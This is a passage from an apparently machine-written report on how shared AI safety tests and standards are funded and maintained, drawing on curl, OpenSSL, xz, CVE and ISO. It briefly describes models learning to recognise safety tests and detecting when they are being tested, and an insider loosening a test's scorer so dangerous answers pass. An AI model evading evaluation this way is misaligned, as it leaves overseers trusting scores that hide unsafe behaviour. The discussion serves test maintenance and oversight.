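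Other evidence suggests that pay need not weaken motivation. Jeffrey Roberts, Il-Horn Hann and Sandra Slaughter (2006) studied developers of the Apache web server and found that paid developers contributed more than average, with no sign that pay had weakened their enjoyment of the work. Field studies of blood donation, a classic case in this debate, have mostly found that rewards increase donations. Duong's five months of unpaid work also count against the idea that a grant destroys the will to work for free, though he was hoping for another grant.

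Paying people to work on safety tests probably poses the greatest risk to volunteer effort when the payments are small and for jobs volunteers already enjoy, or when only a few people in a group doing the same work are paid. Paying someone to check answer keys or update old software is less risky because people do less of that work voluntarily.

### What a bounty leaves behind

Suppose a bounty pays £6,000 each for 60 new tests a year, or £360,000 in total, and each test needs five hours of upkeep a year. After three years, the collection holds 180 tests and needs 900 hours of unfunded upkeep a year. At £100 an hour, the bottom of the UK institute's range, that work is worth £90,000 a year, a quarter of the bounty budget. After twelve years, the upkeep would cost as much as the whole bounty.

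The funder could instead pay £5,400 on acceptance and hold back £600 until the test has worked for a year. Five hours of repairs would take £500 worth of the author's time, so the £600 would make them worth doing. Authors would then do 300 hours of upkeep on the newest 60 tests. Someone has to check each test before the funder pays the rest. At an hour a test, that adds 60 hours, which leaves the maintainers with 660 hours of work.

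| Payment scheme | Maintainers' hours a year, after three years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| £6,000 on acceptance | 900 | 3,000 |
| £600 held back for one year | 660 | 2,760 |
| £600 held back for each of three years | 180 | 2,280 |

The savings in the table depend on every author doing the repairs, and they don't stop the maintainers' hours from growing. Every year, the holdback period ends for another 60 tests, and their authors stop looking after them. To keep the maintainers' hours constant, the funder would have to keep paying for each test as long as people use it, or the maintainers would have to retire as many tests as they add.

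The payment is also too small for tests that need much more than the average five hours of repairs. An author whose test needs ten hours would spend £1,000 worth of time to collect £600, and would probably not do the repairs. The maintainers would then be left with the tests that need the most work, though the funder would still have the £600, which would pay for six of the ten hours.

The contract would also have to define a working test as one that runs and produces valid scores. Checking on an unannounced date would discourage authors from leaving a test broken for eleven months and fixing it in the twelfth. The funder and the author would have to agree who bears the loss when an outside service the test depends on shuts down, as happened with TruthfulQA's judges.

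Most of the benefit of holding money back may come before the funder accepts a test, because an author who expects to repair the test has a reason to build it with fewer parts that can break.

### Cheap submissions and scarce reviewers

Many software projects now have to review code written by AI agents. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people who had reviewed code and found that they didn't reject AI-written code on principle. They wanted a clear reason for the change, evidence that the contributor had tested it, and a person who would maintain it after it was accepted. If any of these is missing, the reviewer has to supply it. The paper also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code.

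Some of this code is bad. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular software projects for proposed changes that maintainers had labelled as "slop", meaning low-value AI output. They found 1,786 in 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then levelled off. Two projects accounted for 42 per cent of the total, although the search missed any project that rejected such changes without labelling them. Only 14 per cent of the submissions disclosed AI use.

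Other submissions look promising until a reviewer asks for changes. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 33,707 changes written by AI agents. Maintainers accepted 28.3 per cent of them almost immediately, but agents often abandoned the others after feedback, which wasted the reviewer's time. The study's filter, which uses simple features such as the size of the change, flagged a fifth of the submissions and caught 69 per cent of those that would take the most effort to review.

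The curl project, which maintains a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, used to pay people who found security flaws. By January 2026 the share of reports that described a real vulnerability had fallen from more than 15 per cent to less than 5 per cent, according to a Russian-language news item, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), and the project ended the bounty. Reports came back even without the payments, and better AI has created a different problem for the project. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that false reports had practically disappeared since the spring, but hundreds of mostly accurate ones had arrived within a few months, all written with some help from AI.

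Accurate reports take longer to handle than obvious nonsense. Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) puts the work at hours to days each. According to his weekly letter of 24 October 2026, curl was receiving about ten a day that month. At four hours each, those would occupy five people full time.

The curl team refused all security reports in July 2026 so that its members could rest. In October it limited each contributor to two open code submissions at a time. It also made less serious reports public so that anyone could help assess them, as Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). People and services that send reports can also do more of the work. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, many with a suggested fix, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

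People who maintain written documents face the same pressure. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long offered a token $2.56 reward to readers who find errors in his books. In *Moratorium* (2026), he announced that he would not look at reports sent after 25 November until he had published updated lists of known errors. AI was helping readers send reports faster than he could read them, and most repeated what others had already sent. The maintainers of a popular test's answer key could easily end up in the same position.

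AI reviewers can bring maintainers more work, although they seem an obvious way to reduce it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared maintainers who adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, which comments on proposed code before a human decides, with maintainers who had not yet adopted it. Adopters then handled about 10 per cent more submissions, with 14 per cent more comments on each. Submissions from people rose sharply in the first month and later fell below those of the comparison group, while submissions from automated accounts kept rising. With the tool, people's code got through review slightly faster, but automated code took longer.

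Agents also weaken the signalling incentive by making submissions easy to produce. An accepted change is weaker evidence of a contributor's talent if an agent could have written it, so employers may come to value it less. Reviewing could gain some of that value if projects publicly credit the people who do it well.

Bounties also need different terms. An hourly rate for development makes little sense when an agent does most of the building. If agents let applicants supply 240 tests a year instead of 60, upkeep after three years would rise from 900 hours a year to 3,600. Agents can also help with repairs, but they would have to cut the average yearly upkeep per test from five hours to an hour and a quarter to keep the total at 900. A funder could avoid much of this extra upkeep by capping the number of tests it accepts and spending part of the savings on reviewers.

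## What happens when upkeep rests on volunteers or on one government?

Volunteers tend to leave work that nobody asks for, such as reviewing old code, until something breaks. Upkeep that depends on one government can stop when a contract is late or priorities change. AI safety standards are too new to have much of a record under either arrangement. Better evidence comes from shared security infrastructure, the free software and public databases that most of the internet has relied on for decades.

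### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In April 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in the feature that lets two computers check that their connection is still open. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive other data from the server's memory, which sometimes included passwords and encryption keys. The flaw had been in released versions for two years.

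Steve Marquess, who managed the project's finances, told LinuxInsider that the developers were mostly part-time volunteers with full-time jobs. Donations had come to less than $2,000 the year before, a typical amount. ACM Queue calculated that this would pay a good programmer for about 20 hours a year to look after more than half a million lines of code.

OpenSSL had other income, though never more than $1 million a year, according to a 2014 news story archived on the BreachExchange mailing list. Most of it came from companies that hired the developers to add particular features they wanted for themselves. No money went to reviewing or auditing the code, and only one person worked on OpenSSL full time.

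Marquess thought the project needed half a dozen full-time employees, according to IT Pro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*. The first donations after the announcement came to about $9,000, mostly from individuals. Larger sums came when the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, set up a pooled fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. In the five-lab model, every member of such a group gains by leaving it, but fixed pledges prevent that problem until they expire.

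The fund paid for a security audit and for two people to work on OpenSSL full time for three years, according to OpenSSL (2023). The project knew this was a stopgap and tried other sources of income. Sponsorship helped with hardware but was too small and unstable to hire anyone, and contracts for specific features didn't bring in reliable money. Support contracts have been its main source of income since 2020. In August 2023 it had just over 70 of them, which paid for eight full-time consultants. Customers buy technical help, repairs to old versions, or the use of OpenSSL's certificate under FIPS, the US government's rules for cryptography. The library is free, but OpenSSL can withhold all of these from companies that don't pay.

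Even with this income, the work depends on a small group. OpenSSL (2023) found that 20 people with permission to change the code had written 80 per cent of the non-trivial changes.

Money might not have prevented Heartbleed. David Chartier, who ran one of the companies that found the flaw, argued in WFIT's *Who should pay to keep the internet's locks secure* (2014) that free-riding wasn't the problem, because all software has bugs. Later events partly support him. In January 2026 OpenSSL fixed twelve flaws that the security company AISLE had found with AI tools. Some were more than twenty years old, so both the audit and years of paid work had missed them. The money clearly did pay for people with time to check reports and release fixes.

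### How an attacker became a maintainer of xz

The attack on xz Utils exploited a volunteer's exhaustion. Most Linux systems include this free tool for compressing files, and Lasse Collin had maintained it almost alone for many years. In 2022 several accounts complained on the project's mailing list that releases were too slow and pressed Collin to add a maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that xz was "an unpaid hobby project".

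A contributor using the name Jia Tan had been sending useful fixes since late 2021. Collin gradually let this person accept changes and publish releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor, which would have let anyone with a secret key run commands on affected servers through their remote login service. The accounts that complained had little other history and were probably part of the same operation.

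Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and reported the backdoor on 29 March, before it reached the stable versions of the main Linux systems.

A salary might have given Collin less reason to hand over the project, but Jia Tan could have applied for a paid job too. A second trusted maintainer would probably have helped more. Part of the malicious code was in the release packages but not in the public source code, so someone who routinely compared the two could have caught it. Lone volunteers tend to skip dull, recurring checks like this.

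Shared safety tests have a similar weakness. Inspect Evals now accepts code only from approved contributors, but two years of good fixes would probably have earned Jia Tan approval. Someone in that position could loosen a scorer slightly so that a certain kind of dangerous answer passed, and there would be no symptom like the slow logins that exposed the xz backdoor.

### What open-source software costs and is worth

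In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated how much companies gain from free code. They identified the open-source packages companies use from scans of companies' software and of public websites. They then used a standard formula to convert each package's lines of code into months of programming work, which they priced at programmers' wages. Writing every package once would cost about $4.15 billion. If each company had to write its own version of every package it used, the total would be $8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times as much.

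The second figure is a doubtful measure of value. A company that lost a free library would usually buy a substitute or share the cost of one, so $8.8 trillion is closer to an upper limit for the packages in the data. The figure also depends heavily on wages, ranging from $2.59 trillion at Indian pay to $13.18 trillion at American pay. Lines of code are a crude guide to effort, since a thousand lines of encryption take far more care than a thousand lines of page layout. But the data leave out operating systems such as Linux, and including them would raise the total.

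Neither figure includes upkeep, but they allow a rough comparison. If maintaining a package each year costs 20 per cent of what it cost to write, maintaining all of them would cost $830 million a year, or about 0.01 per cent of $8.8 trillion. Even if the true value were a hundred times smaller, a year's upkeep would cost less than 1 per cent of it. So companies can hardly be underfunding this work because it costs more than it is worth to them.

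Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou also found that 5 per cent of developers created 96 per cent of the $8.8 trillion in value. A funder therefore needs to support only a few thousand of the people who write open-source code, but it has to find them before they burn out.

### How the world's list of software flaws nearly lost its funding

Security teams around the world use CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a free public list of known software flaws, each with its own number. Without these numbers, two companies could warn about the same flaw under different names, and their customers wouldn't know whether they had one problem or two. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs CVE, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for it.

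On Tuesday 15 April 2025, MITRE confirmed that funding for the CVE program would lapse the next day. CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reported that the $57.8 million contract already included an option to continue until 16 March 2026, so CISA extended it by exercising that option.

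CPO Magazine reported that Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, later called the scare a "workflow issue" with contract paperwork and denied that anyone had shown an intention to stop paying. This explanation is only partly reassuring, because if it is right, a service used worldwide came within hours of losing its funding even though its only funder wanted to keep it.

Several groups quickly prepared alternatives. Members of CVE's board announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to remove what they considered a single point of failure (Security Boulevard, *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program*, 2025). The EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database that May, and Luxembourg's computer emergency centre launched a system that lets organisations issue numbers without a central authority. Some companies reserved blocks of CVE numbers in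 case the supply stopped.

These alternatives provide a backup if CVE fails, but they could also make it less useful. CVE is useful because everyone refers to the same list. If several lists number the same flaw differently, someone has to keep matching them up, which is another maintenance job.

CISA does not want to give up the CVE programme. Its 2025 plan for the programme called privatisation "not the answer" and promised to keep the data free. The Energy Central opinion piece *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying* said that the CVE Foundation had more than enough funding lined up to take over and that CISA was campaigning hard to stop it. Nobody has tested whether the foundation's backers would pay year after year.

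By March 2026, CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the CVE contract so that it was no longer about to expire. Sources cited in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) believed that CVE had moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. According to daily.dev's summary of the article (2026), even CVE's board members couldn't see the contract's terms. The programme looks safer than it did, but outsiders can't verify much of that.

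Members of Congress want to write CVE into law and planned to do so through the annual defence bill, according to *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member, compared the proposal with the current arrangement in an article for the security company runZero (2026).

| | In July 2026 | Under the proposed amendment |
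|---|---|---|
| Who runs CVE | MITRE, with CISA as sponsor | CISA |
| Board | 21 full members and 3 liaisons | At most 15 members, up to 7 of them permanent |
| Appointments | CISA has no power to appoint | CISA's director appoints the rotating members and can remove members only for specific causes |
| Money | CISA pays from year to year | Funds stay available until spent, and foreign contributions are allowed |

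Beardsley likes much of this but worries that a list under explicit American control would encourage other countries to build their own. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its defence bill on 22 July while the Senate's version was stalled. The Senate text that Beardsley described didn't mention CVE. DiMolfetta wrote in August that formalising the programme could strengthen its foundation, but that officials were warning against rules that could limit its ability to adapt (*A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026).

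By then the number of new flaws had become a bigger problem than the contract. CVE had published more than 67,000 records in 2026 by mid-September, and *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reported a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year, about twice the total for 2025. AI tools account for much of the increase. CISA responded in September with a plan for a "Quality Era", but *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) described experts as sympathetic but unconvinced. Secure funding had kept the list running, but Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, complained that a large and growing share of new records don't identify the affected software in a machine-readable form, and that nothing in the plan would change this.

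### The backlog at the US vulnerability database

A second agency, NIST, runs the National Vulnerability Database, where its analysts add a severity score and a list of affected products to each CVE record. Many security tools use this information to flag urgent repairs.

In February 2024 NIST suddenly slowed this work, and thousands of records piled up. It hired a contractor and expected to clear the backlog by the end of September, but missed that date. In 2025 its analysts processed nearly 42,000 records, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, and still didn't catch up. Starks reported that submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, or about 29 per cent a year. At that rate, a 45 per cent increase in output makes up for only a year and a half of growth.

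In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every software flaw in its vulnerability database. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to be using and to flaws in software that is used by the federal government or considered critical. It moved most of the older backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled". This is a sensible way to ration scarce analysts, and NIST was open about it. But when money ran short, the government that paid for the database gave priority to its own software. A hospital in Brazil that relies on the same database may run different software, and flaws in that software may go unanalysed.

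### The case for public money and the case against it

A government can solve the free-rider problem within its borders because no company can opt out of tax. It can also keep a standard free, so small developers, academics and critics can use it as easily as the largest labs. A tax-funded maintainer doesn't need to sell features to pay for reviewing old code. Public money is unlikely to merely replace private giving where private giving is as low as it was at OpenSSL.

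Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, argue for public funding of shared AI infrastructure on similar grounds. They write that safety work, such as testing models for harmful behaviour, needs sustained investment that volunteers and poorly funded organisations can't reliably provide. They add that much of the value of community-built evaluations often goes to large firms that keep their own models closed. This can also be a reason against public funding, because taxpayers would be paying for upkeep that very rich companies could afford. The public does benefit if the tests make those companies' models safer, but a government might reasonably ask the companies to pay first, for example through a compulsory levy.

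Political change is a more serious difficulty. The White House sought to cut $490 million from CISA's budget of about $3 billion for 2026, and resistance in Congress reduced the cut to between $130 million and $300 million, according to ASIS International's *2027 federal budget proposal*. For 2027, the White House proposed a cut of $707 million. In the budget text quoted by AFCEA, it accuses some of the agency's programmes of censoring Americans. That dispute is unrelated to CVE's work of numbering software flaws, but CVE depends on the same agency. The US centre that tests AI models also depends on yearly appropriations, and UK AISI's funding for Inspect Evals shrank in 2025 while demand for the collection grew.

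Tax funding also doesn't stop countries from free-riding on each other. Suppose a country receives a quarter of the world's benefit from a standard, and its government counts only that quarter. With the same diminishing returns as in the five-lab model, it would fund a sixteenth of the amount that would be best for the world. Other governments would have little reason to add to it. The proposed CVE law would let them contribute, but they could keep using the list for free if they didn't.

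Several governments could share the cost, provided they pool their money. Tan and colleagues describe how European countries each used public computing grants to train AI models in their own languages, dividing the resources among so many projects that none had enough for a leading model. If five governments each maintained a separate collection of safety tests, they would probably waste money in the same way, and developers would have five sets of scores that nobody could compare.

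### How Germany and the AI companies pay maintainers

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is a public body whose main job is to pay for the upkeep of open-source software. The government started it in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund. By late 2024 it had committed more than €23 million to about 60 projects, including curl and the desktop software GNOME. That averages nearly €400,000 per project.

Most of the money is payment for agreed work, not a donation. A project proposes specific tasks, such as replacing an outdated component or improving its automated tests, and the agency pays as the project reaches milestones. Taxpayers can check whether the work was done, but this arrangement suits a planned overhaul better than the daily work of answering bug reports. The agency also runs a fellowship that pays individual maintainers for their time, including time spent reviewing code and preparing releases.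 The fellowship resembles the grant Duong had for his work on Inspect, except that an agency with a continuing budget can renew it.

The agency survived a change of government in 2025 and now gets its money from Germany's new digital ministry. Surviving one such change is encouraging, but the agency still depends on a single national budget, even though the whole world uses what it repairs. A 2025 OpenForum Europe study, commissioned by GitHub, proposed a European version with at least €350 million over seven years, which would spread the cost and the political risk across countries.

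AI companies have also begun to pay for open-source security, partly because their models help people find flaws faster than maintainers can handle them. In January 2026 Anthropic pledged $1.5 million over two years to the Python Software Foundation, which looks after Python, the programming language most AI researchers use. In March the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million from a group that included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. That would employ about 36 technical staff for one year, at IFP's estimate of $350,000 each. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of Linux, warned that grants alone wouldn't solve the problem AI tools were causing for security teams.

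Neither grant was for AI safety tests, but the second brought rival labs together to pay for something they all depend on, without another crisis like Heartbleed to prompt them. They had a strong private reason to contribute, since a flaw in shared software exposes their own servers and customers.

### Where the comparison with AI safety standards breaks down

The economics of shared AI safety standards are much like those of OpenSSL. Rival companies use the same free resource, a few people do most of the upkeep, and buyers pay more readily for new features than for checks on old work. The cost of safety standards may be easier to share, because only a handful of frontier labs depend on them heavily, while OpenSSL had millions of users who could never have met to divide the cost.

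The comparison fails because neglect can be harder to notice in a safety test than in software. Heartbleed leaked data, and once it was public, anyone could check whether a server was vulnerable. An outdated safety test may pass every model. Suppose 10 of 100 models are unsafe, and a new test catches 9 of them without failing any safe ones, so 91 models pass. A few years later, 10 of 100 models are still unsafe, but the same test catches only 2 because models have learned to recognise it. Now 98 pass, so the industry looks safer even though just as many models are unsafe.

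Companies also have less reason to fix an outdated safety test than an insecure software library, because the library puts them at risk while an easy test lets them release their products. The people best placed to notice that a test is too easy work at the companies that benefit, at least until a model causes harm that outsiders can trace back to the test. OpenSSL got pooled funding after a public failure, but a safety test may never fail in a way that is so clearly due to poor maintenance.

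Maintainers could make it easier to see which tests are out of date. NIST's backlog drew complaints because anyone could count the unprocessed records, and a test collection could similarly publish the date each test was last checked. Maintainers could also regularly run every test on a few models deliberately trained to misbehave, and repair any test that stopped catching them. They would have to update those models too, since a test that still catches a crude model from 2024 may miss one that can detect when it is being tested.

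## Can standards pay for themselves through sales, membership fees and certification?

Sales, membership fees and certification can keep a standards organisation running, but they rarely pay for all the work of keeping a standard correct. Each method turns a public good at least partly into a club good by withholding something from people who don't pay, whether the text, membership benefits or a certificate that a product has passed. The choice of method affects who gets shut out and which customers the organisation has to please.

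| Method | Does it raise money for repair? | Does it keep out people who need the standard? | Does it bias the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling the document | It pays for running the process, but not for the experts' time | Yes, especially people who need many standards | Slightly, towards more documents and more editions |
| Membership fees | Yes, if members get something that outsiders can't | Not if the text stays free, but outsiders miss the extras | Towards the interests of the largest payers |
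| Certification | Yes, and income grows with use | The text can stay free, but small developers may not afford an audit | Towards requirements that paying applicants can pass |

### What selling a standard pays for

ISO (2023) charges 225 Swiss francs (CHF) for the 51-page ISO/IEC 42001. That is a small expense for a company about to pay auditors, but a researcher comparing all 44 of SC 42's published standards would need CHF 9,900 if each cost the same. Buying one standard also tends to lead to buying another, and ISO offers 10 per cent off to customers who buy 42001 together with its information-security standard or with ISO/IEC 42005, another AI standard.

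Sales of standards brought ISO about CHF 22.0 million in 2024, or 44 per cent of its income, according to ISO's *Shaping the future through standards*. Roughly two-thirds of this was royalties from national standards bodies, which sell ISO's documents in their own countries, and the rest was ISO's own net sales. Membership fees brought in slightly more, at CHF 22.6 million. ISO ended the year with an operating surplus of CHF 40,000, so without the sales it would have had to nearly double its fees or cut its spending by more than two-fifths. The national bodies would have had to pay any increase in fees while also losing their own sales income.

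Most of this money doesn't reach the people who write the standards. ISO spent CHF 44.6 million on operations in 2024 and had 25,703 documents in its store, or about CHF 1,700 per document. Suppose 20 experts each spend 300 hours on one standard over five years, at CHF 100 an hour. Their employers contribute CHF 600,000 of labour, while ISO spends less than CHF 9,000 on an average document over the same period. ISO surely spends more on a new AI standard than on an old one for screw threads, but not enough to close that gap. Sales pay for the editing, ballots and publication that a revision needs, while the drafting is left to whoever can afford to send experts.

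Selling copies would work even less well for a collection of tests. The full three-person team that Arcadia Impact wanted for Inspect Evals would have cost £360,000 a year. Covering that at about £200 a copy would take 1,800 sales every year, and probably far fewer organisations run such tests seriously. A test that needs repairs every month also suits a subscription better than a single purchase, because a one-off buyer contributes nothing to the next year's repairs.

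ISO has long defended its prices by arguing that sales cover an important part of its costs and help keep its work impartial. The impartiality argument is a good one, because when thousands of customers each pay a few hundred francs, none of them can change the text by threatening to stop paying. Sales income gives a publisher some reason to split a subject into several documents or to issue new editions early, but these biases are mild compared with those that come from depending on a few large sponsors.

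### When a standard for sale becomes part of the law

Charging for a standard is harder to defend once people need it to understand their legal duties. Public.Resource.Org, a Californian non-profit that puts legal texts and standards online, has fought over this in Europe and the United States.

In the European case, Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests, including copyright. On 5 March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure (CJEU, 2024). Kanevskaia explains in *Is it really all about the money* that the Court held that harmonised standards should be free of charge because they form part of EU law. The Court didn't decide whether copyright protects them.

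The Court's reasoning should also apply to EN 18286, the AI quality-management standard that the Commission cited in October 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such status under the AI Act and can stay on sale. A standard can therefore lose its sales income just when the most companies have to read it.

In the American case, three standards bodies, led by ASTM, sued Public.Resource.Org for copyright infringement after it posted standards incorporated into government rules. In September 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled that posting them for non-commercial purposes was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. The court accepted that free copies could reduce sales but found little proof that they had. Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for 15 years, and ASTM's sales had risen over that time.

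The judges also pointed out that standards bodies update their texts more often than regulators update the rules that cite them. Engineers may therefore keep buying the latest edition even if the one with legal force is free. This gives publishers a financial reason to keep their standards up to date, but someone who relies on the free edition can obey the law and still miss a correction.

Congress has considered a compromise, the Pro Codes Act, which would let standards bodies keep copyright in standards incorporated into law if they made those standards free to read online. In July 2024 the bill fell just short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House of Representatives under a fast-track procedure.

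### Europe's move towards free access

The European Commission began releasing harmonised standards on request, though the process was slow. One applicant appealed in July 2024 after the Commission missed its deadline, and received a first reply only in November, according to a decision by the European Commission (2025). The reply gave a link that required an EU Login account. For one standard on environmental labels, the Commission held only the cover and foreword in English.

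ISO and IEC are fighting the change because many European standards reuse their texts. They have asked the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision of 27 September 2024 that granted access to international standards belonging to them (*Action brought on 6 December 2024*, 2025). If they lose, they will have a reason to keep their texts out of European law. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists the effect of access on the use of international standards among the problems behind the EU's current reform. If they did withhold their AI texts, JTC 21 could have to write and maintain separate European ones on subjects that SC 42 already covers, with many of the same experts.

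The Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation on 6 October 2026. It would write the court's rule into legislation and give everyone free access to standards developed under EU law through dedicated repositories, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The Commission also expects its changes to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported that companies could use interim texts to support a claim of conformity. Interim texts would help in a field that changes as fast as AI, but somebody would have to correct them as well as the final standards, and free access would limit the income from both.

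Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on the proposal. Orgalim, a federation of European technology industries, has asked for a "financially viable" solution on access and for tax incentives for companies that take part in standards work. These would at least help with the largest cost, the experts' time. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published with two other business groups on 3 December, welcomes the proposal's objectives but calls for stronger representation of small companies. Free copies would save those companies money, but many still couldn't spare anyone to attend the meetings.

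The standards bodies' main reply is that free copies take away the money that pays for maintaining standards. Fortuna (2024), in *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding*, wrote that the judgment could slow a lucrative business. The accounts don't show a fall in income so far. ISO's income from royalties and net sales rose by 1.8 per cent in 2024, and IEC reported the highest income in its history for 2025. But the Commission granted access to their texts only in late September 2024, and both organisations sell many standards that no European law cites. IEC also had record spending in 2025 and has introduced new ways of raising revenue, so its total income is weak evidence about sales.

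The loss is likely to be uneven. A body that sells thousands of standards can use income from the ones that remain on sale to maintain the free ones. A small organisation with a single AI standard would lose all its sales income if a law adopted the text, and would need another source of money before then.

### What members pay for

A membership organisation can give its standard away and still raise money if members get something else. In the five-lab model, a lab gains 3 salaries by leaving a group of five that shares the cost of a free test collection. To stop it from leaving, the group would have to offer each member extra benefits worth more than 3 salaries, which is over $1 million a year at IFP's estimate of $350,000 for a technical employee.

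Closing the collection to non-members would keep labs from leaving the group, even without any extras. A lab that left would have to make its own substitute and would net only 1 salary instead of 5. But academics, critics and small developers would also lose access, and the maintainers would no longer get bug reports from them.

The Frontier Model Forum combines free publications with private benefits. Its member companies fund it, and anyone can read its technical reports. Members can also share information about vulnerabilities and threats under an agreement they announced in 2025. A rival that doesn't join can still use the reports, but it doesn't get the confidential warnings. The forum admits only companies that build the most capable models, so a university or small developer can't join just by paying, even if it could use the same warnings.

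MLCommons makes a similar distinction within a single benchmark, AILuminate. Anyone can download a sample of the prompts, but an official grade depends on hidden ones. MLCommons can therefore restrict part of the service without hiding how the benchmark works. Hiding the prompts also helps keep them out of models' training data, a justification that doesn't apply to a paywall around an ordinary scoring script.

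The Information Security Forum, whose members get its security guidance, research and tools, is a closer match for the club model. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists a chapter called "Securing a return on your investment". An organisation that sells membership this way has to keep showing companies what they gain by renewing, and a new tool is easier to show than an old one that still works. The income is steady enough to fund maintenance, but the need for renewals pushes the organisation to spend some of it on new products.

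Fees usually depend on the size of the member. The Linux Foundation has long charged $500,000 a year for platinum membership and $100,000 for gold, while small companies can join as silver members for about $5,000. Basing fees on headcount also avoids the false signals that Samuelson worried about, because a company can more easily understate how much it values a standard than hide its employees. Size is still only a rough guide to how much a member benefits, since a bank with 100,000 staff may run a safety test once a year while a lab with 1,000 runs it every day.

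ISO's 172 members pay an average of about CHF 132,000 each in fees, though richer countries pay much more than poor ones. In return, a national body can help draft the standards and earn money by selling them at home. If free access reduces those sales, membership also becomes less valuable, so ISO can't simply rely on fees to replace sales revenue.

Large fees can also buy votes or board seats, but the members who pay them have influence even without either. If a consortium gets $500,000 a year from one company and $5,000 from each of its small members, losing the large member would cost it as much as losing a hundred small ones. Its staff therefore have a reason to answer the large member's complaints first, even if no rule tells them to.

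### Earning money from certificates

Under a certification model, the standard is free to read and companies pay for proof that they meet it. The owner of a standard can certify companies itself or license auditors to do it. IEC, for example, has four conformity assessment systems, one of which covers equipment used where gas or dust could explode. ISO doesn't certify anyone. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate pays a separate certification body, so ISO may earn CHF 225 or less from a customer who spends many thousands on the audit.

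The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that launched publicly in 2025, connects the standard to the certificate more directly. It publishes AIUC-1, a free standard for AI agents that covers risks such as data leaks, harmful output and unreliable actions. Independent auditors check an applicant's controls, testers try to make the agent fail, and AIUC offers insurance for agents that pass. The certificate lasts a year, and tests are repeated every quarter.

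AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, or 20 times in the five years ISO allows between reviews. Certification suits this pace because customers come back each year and expect the requirements to cover the latest attacks. If the owner kept $5,000 from each certificate, 200 customers would bring in $1 million a year, enough for nearly three technical employees at IFP's rate. But AIUC launched with $15 million from investors, so its updates don't yet prove that certificates can pay for revising the standard.

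Making a standard free to read doesn't guarantee developers access to the market. If large customers start to insist on a certificate, a small developer that meets every requirement but can't pay for the audit will lose sales. Developers of free models are in a worse position, because they may have no customers to pass the cost on to.

The owner of the standard also has a reason to let applicants pass. A company that expects to fail won't apply, and one that does fail may choose an easier scheme next year. The owner could respond by weakening the requirements, or by favouring those that are easy to satisfy with paperwork. Frequent updates also give it more chances to remove requirements that customers dislike.

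*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, showed that who pays an auditor can greatly affect what the auditor reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had a second team recheck some readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

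The same remedy could work for AI audits, but rechecking an AI agent would be harder than remeasuring a chimney, because the agent may behave differently the next day if its developer has updated the model. The experiment also tested dishonest auditing under a fixed limit, so it doesn't show what happens when the organisation that earns the fees can change the limit.

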